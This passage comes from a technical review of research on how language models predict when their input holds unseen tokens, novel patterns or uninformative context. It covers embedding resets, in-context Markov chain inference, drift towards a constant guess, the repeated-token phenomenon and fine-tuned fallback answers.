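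Embeddings that are repeatedly reset cannot store anything for long, but a model needs stored knowledge when the context is uninformative. Anand and colleagues therefore tried temporary forgetting, in which the resets stop partway through training. The resulting models used memorised classes for common words and the context for rare and unseen ones. In the most skewed version of the task, accuracy on the rarest words rose from near zero to nearly perfect. The approach also worked for a small next-token model that had to learn labels for tokens, with resets every 1,000 steps for the first 8,000 steps.

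A variant of the training method, for models that have already finished pretraining, leaves the original embeddings intact. It was used to fine-tune GPT-2 large on Wikipedia sentences for 2,000 steps. At each step, about 10% of the tokens were given random embeddings, and the original embeddings were restored afterwards. The table shows the model's accuracy on the syllogism.

| Subject of the syllogism | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning with random embeddings |
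|---|---|---|
| Ordinary letter | 0.933 | 0.923 |
| Unseen token | 0.02 | 0.927 |

Ordinary fine-tuning on the same sentences left accuracy on unseen tokens well below chance, so the improvement came from the random embeddings, not the extra text. The improvement is notable because the training sentences contained no syllogisms, but it was shown for only one model and one form of argument.

### A later test with logic problems

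*To See the Unseen* (Lazić, Fowl and colleagues, 2026) tested resets on a harder task. Each problem gives some facts and up to 40 rules such as "If A then B", and the model must decide whether a given statement follows. It has to write out its reasoning before answering, so it must produce the symbols as well as read them. Lazić and colleagues trained small ten-layer transformers on sets of 150 to 9,600 symbols and kept 100 others for testing.

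A standard transformer failed even when only the symbol in the question was unseen. It had learned never to produce that symbol, so in its reasoning it left the symbol out or wrote a familiar one instead. Lazić and colleagues added copy attention, a set of attention heads that pass input embeddings directly to the output. With this change, a model trained on 9,600 symbols could handle a single unseen symbol. Models trained on 600 or 2,400 symbols could too early in training, but later lost the ability.

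When every symbol was unseen, copy attention alone did not help. Lazić and colleagues trace this partly to a collapse of the symbols' vectors, which in these models serve as both input and output vectors. They prove that if two tokens never occur in training, each step of gradient descent limits the distance between their output vectors:

new distance ≤ (1 − ηλ + η · r² · p) · old distance

Here η is the learning rate, λ is the strength of weight decay, r is the maximum length of the last layer's output vector, and p is the highest probability the model gives to either token. As the model learns that the tokens never occur, p approaches zero. Once r² · p is below λ, the distance shrinks at every step.

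In the experiments, the vectors came to point in almost the same direction even without weight decay, where the bound does not guarantee any shrinkage. A likely reason is that training pushes the output vectors of all under-trained tokens in a common direction. If this shared component becomes large, the vectors point in almost the same direction even if the differences between them remain.

The next table shows how resets and other changes affected performance when all the symbols were unseen.

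| Treatment of the vectors | Standard transformer | With copy attention |
|---|---|---|
| Trained normally | Fails | Fails |
| Frozen at their random starting values | Works | Works better, or with fewer training symbols |
| Reset every 100 steps throughout | Works with enough training symbols | Works |
| Reset every 100 steps for the first 10,000 of 50,000 steps | Fails once the resets stop | Works, except with 150 training symbols |

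Resets throughout training were therefore enough to pass this test, but temporary resets were enough only with copy attention. Lazić and colleagues write that Anand's tests did not require a model to copy symbols. That is true of the syllogism, where the answer is a familiar letter, but the noun-and-adjective task requires the model to output unseen words. The model has only two words to tell apart in that task, while a logic problem can have 20 symbols. Similar vectors may cause more errors when there are more symbols to tell apart.

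Freezing the vectors considerably raised the loss of small models on ordinary web text, whereas copy attention slightly lowered it.

Lazić and colleagues also found signs of collapse in Google's Gemma 3 models, whose vocabulary includes 99 tokens reserved for later use. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and about 0 for unrelated ones. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the average was 0.78 among the unused tokens and 0.09 among ordinary ones. In the 27-billion-parameter model, the averages were 0.24 and 0.01.

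When fine-tuned on logic problems, the smallest version reached about 90% accuracy in under 500 steps with letters or adjectives as symbols, but needed about 5,000 steps with the unused tokens.

In practice, a new symbol is more often a new combination of familiar tokens, such as an invented variable name. In a preliminary experiment, models handled new names well when the names were no longer than those in training. When the names were one token longer, the models performed worse and often cut them short. New symbols can therefore be difficult for a model even when every token is well trained.

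### Which rule does a prediction follow?

Copying a repeated sequence is the simplest case, because each token has one correct successor. A Markov chain is a random process in which several symbols can follow the current one, with probabilities that depend only on the current symbol. If the chain is new to a model, the model has to estimate those probabilities from the sequence so far.

In the sequence A B A B A C A B A, the only possible symbols are A, B and C. One way to predict the next symbol is to count what has followed the current one, A. So far, B has followed it three times and C once. Another way is to count all the symbols regardless of order, which gives five As, three Bs and one C. Add-one smoothing adds one to every count, so a symbol that has not yet occurred in that position still gets some probability.

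| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count what followed A | 1/7 | 4/7 | 2/7 |
| Count all symbols | 6/12 | 4/12 | 2/12 |

The rules assign the highest probability to different next symbols, so a model's prediction shows which rule it resembles. Counting successors is a bigram rule, like the local predictor, but its counts come from the input rather than the training text.

Adding exactly one is more than a convention. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* explains that it gives the optimal prediction if, before any symbols appear, every possible set of transition probabilities is equally likely. The result is a compromise between the observed frequencies and an even guess. After four successors of A, the observed share of B is 3/4 and the even guess is 1/3, and the rule weights them 4/7 and 3/7:

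4/7 · 3/4 + 3/7 · 1/3 = 4/7

After 40 successors, the observed frequencies would have a weight of 40/43, or about 0.93. This rule assumes that what follows one symbol is unrelated to what follows another. If the two are related, a model can do better by also using counts from shorter contexts, as backoff does.

In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on sequences from many random Markov chains. At first the models gave every symbol the same probability. They then learned to count how often each symbol appeared in the sequence, and later switched rapidly to counting which symbols had followed earlier occurrences of the current one. In the example, the symbol predicted as most likely would change from none to A and then to B. The researchers found evidence that learning the simpler count may delay learning the better one,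 perhaps because the simpler count already gives fairly good predictions.

### Recalling a known process or inferring a new one

A model can also predict by recalling a chain from its training. Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, studied when this happens. They generated between 4 and 2,048 random chains, each with ten symbols, and trained a two-layer transformer on 512-symbol sequences, each freshly drawn from one of these chains. They tested it on new sequences from the same chains and on sequences from new chains.

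They compared its predictions with four strategies. Two of them infer the process from the input alone, by counting either all symbols or successors. The other two retrieve chains from training, and use the same counts to judge which chain probably produced the sequence:

p(next | context) ∝ Σₙ p(chain n) · p(context | chain n) · p(next | last symbol, chain n)

Imagine that training included only two chains, equally common. After A, chain 1 gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, and chain 2 gives them 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. The chains are otherwise identical. In the example sequence, B followed A three times and C once, so the likelihoods are in the ratio

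(0.8³ · 0.1) : (0.1³ · 0.8) = 64 : 1

Retrieval therefore gives B a probability of 0.79, close to chain 1's value, whereas counting successors gives it 0.57. Retrieval is better if the sequence came from chain 1. But if it came from a new chain in which B follows A 60% of the time and C 30%, more data would only make chain 1 seem more probable relative to chain 2. Retrieval's prediction for B would settle at 0.8, while the counting rule's would approach the correct 0.6.

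Park and colleagues used two tests to find out which strategy a model followed. In the first, they shuffled the symbols in the input, which changes the successors but not the overall counts. If shuffling turns the example into A A A A B B B C A, counting all symbols still gives A a probability of 6/12, but counting successors now gives it 4/7 instead of 1/7. A large change in the model's predictions therefore indicates that it uses successors.

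To detect retrieval, they gave the model sequences from new chains and worked out the transition probabilities implied by its predictions. They then checked whether these probabilities were closer to the chains used in training than to an equally large set of random chains. If the model only counts, they should be equally close to both sets.

With few training chains, the models retrieved memorised chains and did badly on new ones. Early in training, performance on new chains improved abruptly once there were more than about 64 training chains, and was then almost as good as on familiar ones. With a medium number of chains, the models went from retrieval to inference, then slowly lost their ability on new chains as they returned to retrieval, which gives a lower loss on the training chains. In this final stage, Park and colleagues could reconstruct the memorised chains from the feedforward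 layers, which they could not do while the model was inferring.

They also described each model as a linear mixture of the four strategies, with non-negative weights that sum to one. The mixtures fitted almost perfectly. Weights fitted on sequences from familiar chains also predicted how performance on new chains would rise and fall during training. This is a stricter test than that of Bau and Andreas, who chose weights on the same contexts they used to judge the fit.

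When Park and colleagues made the model's embeddings four times as large, it needed 16 times as many training chains before it inferred new ones by counting successors. With only two symbols, even 2,048 chains were not enough for it to do this. Two-symbol chains are much easier to memorise, because each has only two independent probabilities, compared with 90 for a ten-symbol chain.

### Other tests of learning new processes

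Earlier work on numerical problems also suggested that the variety of training tasks matters. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) gave transformers pairs of inputs and outputs from a noisy linear function and asked for the next output, treating each function as a separate task. With up to about 64 training tasks, the models acted as though every new function had to be one of those in training. The main model's behaviour changed between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. With fewer tasks than this, more training brought its predictions closer to those of a model that had memorised the training functions, while with more tasks it brought them closer to those of ridge regression, a standard method that estimates the function from the given examples.

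Above the threshold, the model did slightly worse on its training tasks than perfect memorisation would have, so the training objective alone does not explain why it generalised. More layers or larger embeddings raised the threshold, which agrees with Park's result, while stronger weight decay lowered it.

In 2021, Bau and Andreas trained each network on a single random automaton. *In-Context Language Learning* instead used a different random automaton to generate the strings in each input. The test automata did not appear in training, so a model had to infer each one from the input. Transformers did this much better than recurrent and convolutional networks. They relied on n-gram heads, a form of induction head that searches for earlier matches of several tokens instead of one.

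This mechanism also helps with ordinary text. Building n-gram heads into models with 340 million parameters lowered their perplexity on a large collection of natural text by up to 6.7%.

### A weighted average of memorising and generalising

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, reduced the possible strategies to two. The memorising predictor M is limited to the training tasks, while the generalising predictor G allows any task that the random procedure used to generate them could have produced. Both infer the likely task from the whole input, and they differ only in the range of tasks they allow.

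In the simplest of their three settings, an urn contains balls of several types, and the model predicts the next ball from those already drawn. M compares the draws with the urns from training. G counts the drawn balls and smooths the counts, like the rule in the example above that counts all symbols. The other two settings are linear regression and a classification task.

They describe a transformer's prediction as

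p(next | context) = q · M(next | context) + (1 − q) · G(next | context)

The weight q is between 0 and 1 and depends on how the model was trained, not on the particular input:

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

z = c · N^(1 − a) · (L_G − L_M) − ln 2 · (K_M^b − K_G^b)

N is the number of training steps. L_G and L_M are the average losses of the two predictors on the training tasks, and K_G and K_M measure their complexity. Wurgaft and colleagues estimated complexity by compressing the code and data that each predictor needs and taking the smallest file size. They fitted the constants a, b and c to the transformer's behaviour.

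In the formula, M's greater accuracy on the training tasks raises z, while its greater complexity lowers z. M is more complex because it has to store all the training tasks. Suppose the accuracy term is 0.1 · √N and the complexity term is 20. After 10,000 steps, z is −10 and q is almost 0, so the model generalises. After 40,000 steps, z is 0 and the two predictors have equal weight. After 90,000 steps, z is 10 and the model relies almost entirely on memory. If more training tasks doubled the complexity term to 40, the predictors would reach equal weight after 160,000 steps instead of 40,000.

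This explains both main findings about new processes. The ability to infer them fades with training because evidence for the memorising predictor builds up. The ability lasts longer when there are more tasks to memorise. Wider feedforward layers reduced the fitted penalty for complexity, so larger models memorised more readily.

In each setting, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the formula's three constants to a subset of training conditions and then used the formula to predict the others as well. On average, it explained 97% of the variation in the transformer's predictions for linear regression (R² = 0.97), had an agreement of 0.92 with the transformer for classification, and had a rank correlation of 0.97 with it for the urns.

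However, these figures apply to sequences from the training tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues leave new tasks for later work, so the fit does not directly show how a model behaves on unfamiliar input. They also chose settings where two predictors were enough, while Park's Markov chains needed four.

Like the log-linear interpolation that Bau and Andreas (2021) fitted to their networks, the formula combines two simple predictors. But their predictors use different parts of the input, whereas M and G both use all of it. Wurgaft and colleagues also average the probabilities instead of multiplying them. Averaging is the correct way to combine predictions when one is unsure which predictor is right.

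Even a nearly perfect fit does not prove that averaging is the better description. When q is close to 0 or 1, the average and the product both reduce to a single predictor. They differ measurably only near the crossover, on inputs where M and G disagree.

### New patterns in ordinary language models

These small transformers were all trained on one kind of task. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context (2026)* tested language models with a random walk through a set of words, where each step leads to a neighbouring word in a layout that the models have to infer. The models reliably continued with a valid next word when the walk was in their own response, which the experimenters had begun for them, but often failed when the same kind of walk was in the user's message.

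The models' internal vectors reflected the layout about equally well in both cases, so the models did not fail because they missed the pattern. They may have failed because post-training seems to teach models to separate the instruction from the response, which would make them less likely to continue a sequence from one into the other.

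## When the context stops influencing the prediction

A model can still use a string of new symbols to make predictions if the symbols follow a pattern. If the input contains nothing the model can use, its best prediction is the one it would make without any input. Its output would then resemble neither the local nor the global predictor's.

### The best constant guess

Kang and colleagues found that image and text classifiers often behave this way. They compared each network's outputs with the best constant guess, which is the single output that would give the lowest average training loss if the network had to ignore its input:

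best constant guess = the value f that minimises (1/N) · Σᵢ loss(f, yᵢ)

Here y₁ to y_N are the correct outputs in the training data. The guess depends on the loss. Classifiers normally use the same loss as language models, the average of −log p for the correct outcome, which is known as cross-entropy. If outcome w makes up a share p(w) of the training data, a constant guess q has an average loss of

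−Σ p(w) · log q(w) = H(p) + KL(p, q)

H(p) is the entropy of the outcomes, which does not depend on the guess. KL(p, q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. So the best constant guess is p, the overall frequencies of the outcomes. In next-token prediction the outcomes are tokens, so this is the unigram distribution. For example, if three tokens make up 60%, 30% and 10% of a text, predicting these shares every time gives an average loss of 0.90, while giving each token the same probability gives 1.10.

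### How classifiers drift towards it

Kang and colleagues trained convolutional networks on seven image datasets and DistilBERT, a small transformer, on a dataset of Amazon reviews. Besides cross-entropy, they used two losses for predicting numbers. With squared error, the best constant guess is the average of the training values. With the Gaussian loss, the network predicts a mean and a standard deviation, and the best constant guess is a wide distribution centred on that average.

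They then tested the networks on data that differed from the training data, such as sketches in place of photographs. To measure the difference, they trained a simple classifier to tell the two sets apart and averaged the probability it gave to the right answer for the test set. This score is 0.5 if the sets are indistinguishable and 1 if the classifier always succeeds. As the score rose, the networks' predictions tended to move closer to the best constant guess. This pattern was fairly consistent across the datasets and all three losses.

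Networks trained with a Gaussian loss predicted a larger standard deviation as the inputs became less familiar. This rules out the simpler explanation that unfamiliar inputs just make all the output numbers smaller, which would also make a classifier less certain.

There were exceptions. A digit classifier's predictions moved away from the constant guess when the researchers altered images to fool it. Predictions from a network that estimated ages from photographs moved towards the guess when the researchers blurred the faces, but away from it when they covered the faces in random specks. The network predicted higher ages for the speckled faces, perhaps because the uneven texture resembled wrinkles. An input can therefore be very unfamiliar and still contain something that resembles a clue the network has learned to use. A common word at the end of a nonsensical sentence may have the same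 effect on a language model.

None of the tasks was next-token prediction. The text model only labelled reviews, and it provides weaker evidence than the image models do. To make the unfamiliar reviews differ more from the training data, Kang and colleagues kept only those the model had misclassified. Models are usually less confident when they are wrong, so this selection alone could have brought the average prediction closer to the constant guess.

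### Why the signal fades

Each layer of a network multiplies its input vector by a matrix of weights and adds constants, called biases. Familiar inputs produce vectors that lie mostly in a small number of directions, and the weights respond mainly to those. An unfamiliar input produces a vector that lies partly outside these directions, so the multiplication gives a smaller result. This shrinkage compounds across layers. If an unfamiliar input kept 70% of its relative strength at each of six layers, 12% would be left at the end, and the biases would largely determine the output.

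Kang and colleagues found that in the later layers of their image networks, the products of weights and vectors became smaller as the inputs became less familiar, and less of each vector lay in the directions that the weights amplify most. They also calculated that if the signal at a late layer were zero, the networks' output would be close to the best constant guess.

Kang and colleagues' theory covers a much simpler case, a deep network trained in infinitely small steps to separate two classes. Training favours weight matrices that pass on little more than a single direction. If an input's vector has almost no component in that direction at even one layer, the final output is close to zero. They suppose that unfamiliar inputs have almost no component in this direction, but the theorem doesn't show it.

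If the last layer has a bias, its value is proportional to the sum of the labels (+1 or −1) of the training examples that the network classifies by the narrowest margin. If 70 of these examples are positive and 30 are negative, the bias favours the positive class. It reflects the balance of the whole training set only if these borderline examples have the same mix of labels as the rest, which the theory does not guarantee.

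Networks can also do the opposite and continue their last trend in a straight line, so their outputs grow without limit. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) points out that probabilities can't do this because they have to add up to one. It also argues that drifting towards a constant is in some ways more dangerous, because people are less likely to suspect a plausible average than an absurdly large number.

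In some language models, a bias appears to store token frequencies. *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (2023) found one in the last block of BERT and GPT-2 that makes frequent words more probable and rare words less probable. Llama models have no such bias in their final normalisation step, so they must store this information elsewhere.

### Token frequencies inside language models

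In *The Direction of Ignorance*, Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026) used linear regression to find a vector d whose dot product with each token's output vector is close to the logarithm of that token's overall frequency. They found such a vector in Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia models with 0.4 to 405 billion parameters. In the Pythia models, whose training checkpoints are public, the vector was absent at the start of training and appeared within a few thousand steps.

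We can then split the final vector for a context, y, into a multiple of d and a remainder at right angles to it. The scores add, so the probabilities multiply:

y = λ · d + remainder

p(w | context) ∝ p_unigram(w)^λ · R(w)

R(w) is the remainder's contribution. The factor λ (unrelated to regularisation strength) measures how strongly overall frequency affects the prediction, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully).

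In Llama-3.2-3B, λ was smaller after "In the Louvre, we can find the" than after "In this world, we can find the", which narrows down the next word much less. Across 200 Wikipedia passages, λ started high and fell as the context grew. When Liu and colleagues switched to a different article partway through, λ jumped back up and then fell again. When they shuffled the tokens of each passage, λ stayed high throughout in Llama-3.2-1B. So λ depends on how much useful information the context contains, not on its length.

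This looks like a drift towards the unigram distribution, but a high λ does not mean that the prediction is close to it. Take the three tokens with frequencies of 60%, 30% and 10%. If λ is 1 and R favours the third token by a factor of 50, the prediction is 10%, 5% and 85%. The local predictor also has this form. By Bayes' rule,

p(w | L) = p_unigram(w) · p(L comes before w) / p(L)

The exponent on the unigram distribution is 1 here, so a model that predicted from the last token alone could also have a high λ. Liu and colleagues' result for shuffled text could therefore come from a model that uses only local context or from one that uses no context at all.

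Individual neurons can also move a prediction towards or away from the unigram distribution. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked for such neurons in the last layer of Pythia 410M. They held one neuron at a time to its average value and measured how much the loss changed, then repeated the test while keeping the part of the scores that follows token frequency unchanged. If most of the effect disappears in the second test, the neuron works mainly by making common tokens more or less probable. They call these token-frequency neurons and also found them in GPT-2 Small and Pythia 1B.

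When one such neuron is more active, it brings predictions closer to the unigram distribution by suppressing common tokens. Stolfo and colleagues infer from this that the model, on average, gives common tokens more probability than their frequency justifies. Liu and colleagues consider these neurons one of several ways a model can adjust λ.

Stolfo and colleagues also found that the less certain Pythia's predictions were, the closer they were to the unigram distribution. This is partly a result of the measure they used, KL(p_unigram, prediction). In the three-token example, a confident prediction of 1%, 1% and 98% has a divergence of 3.25 from the unigram distribution. A prediction that gives all three tokens equal probability has a divergence of only 0.20, although neither prediction is based on token frequency. The tests on single neurons are better evidence because they involve changing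 the model directly. But these tests used ordinary text, so they show what the model does when it is uncertain, which is not necessarily what it does when its input is unfamiliar.

A direct test would give a model meaningless input and compare its predictions with the unigram distribution. In *The Randomness Floor*, Hryszko (2026) gave models empty prompts, random characters and nonsense syllables, but did not make this comparison. Instead, he scored predictions from 0 (all tokens equally likely) to 1 (one token certain). Three large transformers averaged about 0.30 on the meaningless prompts and about 0.34 on meaningful ones.

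Hryszko did not compare this with token frequencies, but Zipf's law allows a rough comparison. Under this law, the second most common word is about half as frequent as the first, the third about a third as frequent, and so on. Such a distribution over 150,000 tokens would score about 0.31, which seems to match.

The match is probably a coincidence. Within each generated text, the transformers' scores had an average standard deviation of 0.44, close to the maximum of 0.46 for scores between 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.30. Nearly all the scores must therefore have been close to 0 or 1, and few can have been near 0.31. A score near 0 would mean that the model assigned almost every token the same probability, which is so unusual for a language model that there may have been an error in recording the probabilities.

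### Long runs of one repeated token

A model asked to repeat a single word many times can break off and write about something else. Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, traced this to a mechanism that normally identifies the first token of a text. In Llama 2, it works in three steps:

1. In the first layer, attention heads prefer tokens that differ from the current one. The first token has nothing before it, so it can attend only to itself, and the result marks it as the first.
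2. One or two neurons in an early layer respond to this mark by making the token's vector extremely long.
3. Later layers then give that token a large share of their attention. Researchers call such a token an attention sink, and earlier work found that it helps models write fluently.

A long run of one token disrupts the first step, because a token near the end can attend to almost nothing but copies of itself. If 990 copies follow ten other tokens and all receive equal attention, the copies supply 99% of the result. The average of identical vectors is the same vector, so the result is almost the same as if the token had attended only to itself. The model then treats the repeated tokens as first tokens. Yona and colleagues prove that as the run grows, the representation of its last token approaches what it would be if that token were the whole input.

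Producing a sink took 450 repetitions in LLaMA-1 7B, 1,000 in Llama 2 7B, 1,200 in Mistral 7B and 4,000 in Llama 3 8B. Setting the responsible neurons to zero made the vectors of both the first token and the repeated tokens much shorter. The researchers also devised a repair that holds such a neuron at a normal value for every token except the first. It prevented the failure in their examples and changed three models' scores on five benchmarks by between −1.8 and +1.0 points.

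The account is incomplete, since repeating some tokens, such as "dust", does not create sinks in Llama 2. The first layer's behaviour was also specific to that model, although the other models had similar neurons.

In the extreme case, only the last token affects the prediction, as with the local predictor. But the local predictor averages over every place where a token occurs, while the model predicts as if the token were the first in a new text. After many repetitions of "poem", LLaMA-1 wrote fluent sentences about the United States in the nineteenth century. The model had lost nearly all the information in its context, but it did not fall back on overall token frequencies, which would have produced a jumble of commas and common words.

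### Fallback answers that training can change

A model has a different fallback when it understands a question but doesn't know the answer. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice and trivia questions. They first measured how unfamiliar each question was to the base model. For trivia, they sampled 12 answers to each question and counted the wrong ones.

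They expected the fine-tuned model to learn a constant guess for unfamiliar questions. This is like the best constant guess above, but averaged over only the training questions unfamiliar to the base model. To test this prediction, they changed the training answers or rewards and kept everything else the same.

| Training | Treatment of unfamiliar training questions | Response as test questions became less familiar |
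|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | A, B, C and D correct equally often | Closer to equal probabilities |
| Multiple choice | Half labelled B, half labelled C | Closer to half B, half C |
| Trivia | True answers | More wrong answers |
| Trivia | "I don't know" | More often "I don't know" |
| Reinforcement learning | Same penalty for abstaining as for a wrong answer | More random guesses |
| Reinforcement learning | No penalty for abstaining | More often abstained |

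In the last two rows, which apply to both kinds of question, the reward was +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. A random guess among four options therefore gets an average reward of 0.25 · 2 − 0.75 · 3 = −1.75. This is better than abstaining when the reward for abstaining is −3, but worse than abstaining when that reward is 0.

Kang, Wallace and colleagues also trained a model on the same number of "I don't know" answers, but spread them at random over familiar and unfamiliar questions. This model did not say "I don't know" more often when a question was unfamiliar, which shows that pairing those answers with unfamiliar questions matters.

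The fallback is therefore learned, and developers can change it. It also still depends partly on the input. To use it, the model has to detect that a question is unfamiliar, and it still has to answer a multiple-choice question with a letter. The question's format therefore still affects the answer even when its subject no longer does. A base model that responds to a garbled prompt with more garbled text may be doing something similar, since it still uses the prompt to work out what kind of text comes next.

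Model size also affects the fallback. According to *From Loops to Oops* (2024), larger Pythia models repeated facts less often than smaller ones and invented more of them. A model that repeats itself is still copying from its context, so its predictions differ from the unigram distribution.

### From one odd word to unreadable text

The 2021 result is compatible with the drift towards a constant guess because the two involve very different amounts of damage to the input. Bau and Andreas misplaced only one common word, so the network could still use both that word and the sentence before it. They used the unigram distribution only as a baseline. In a heavily corrupted text, the network may be unable to use either the latest word or the text before it.

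Suppose we replace half of the tokens in a text with random tokens drawn from the unigram distribution. The chance that the last two tokens are both original is then one in four, and the chance that the last ten all are is about one in a thousand. Exact phrases disappear quickly, but half of the original words remain and may still reveal the topic. Information about the topic could therefore outlast information about word order.

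If random tokens replace the whole text, the context contains no information about the next token, which is also random, so the unigram distribution is the correct prediction. A model that moves towards this distribution as random tokens replace more of the text would be responding reasonably to its input, even if the fading signal in Kang's image networks produces a similar result for a different reason.

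No published study appears to increase such damage gradually and measure, at each step, how close a language model's predictions are to the local predictor, the global predictor and the unigram distribution. Some experiments cover part of this. Kang, Wallace and colleagues tracked the change from correct answers to a fallback as questions became less familiar, but all their questions were readable. Yona and colleagues varied the number of repetitions, but measured the length of internal vectors, not the distance between predictions. Liu and colleagues compared intact text with fully shuffled text, with no steps in between.

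The missing experiment would be fairly simple to run on a Pythia model. One could replace a growing share of the tokens before the last one and calculate the total variation distance from the model's prediction to each of the three predictors. The last token would need distinctive continuations, as "United" has. After a comma, the local predictor may be too close to the unigram distribution to tell them apart.
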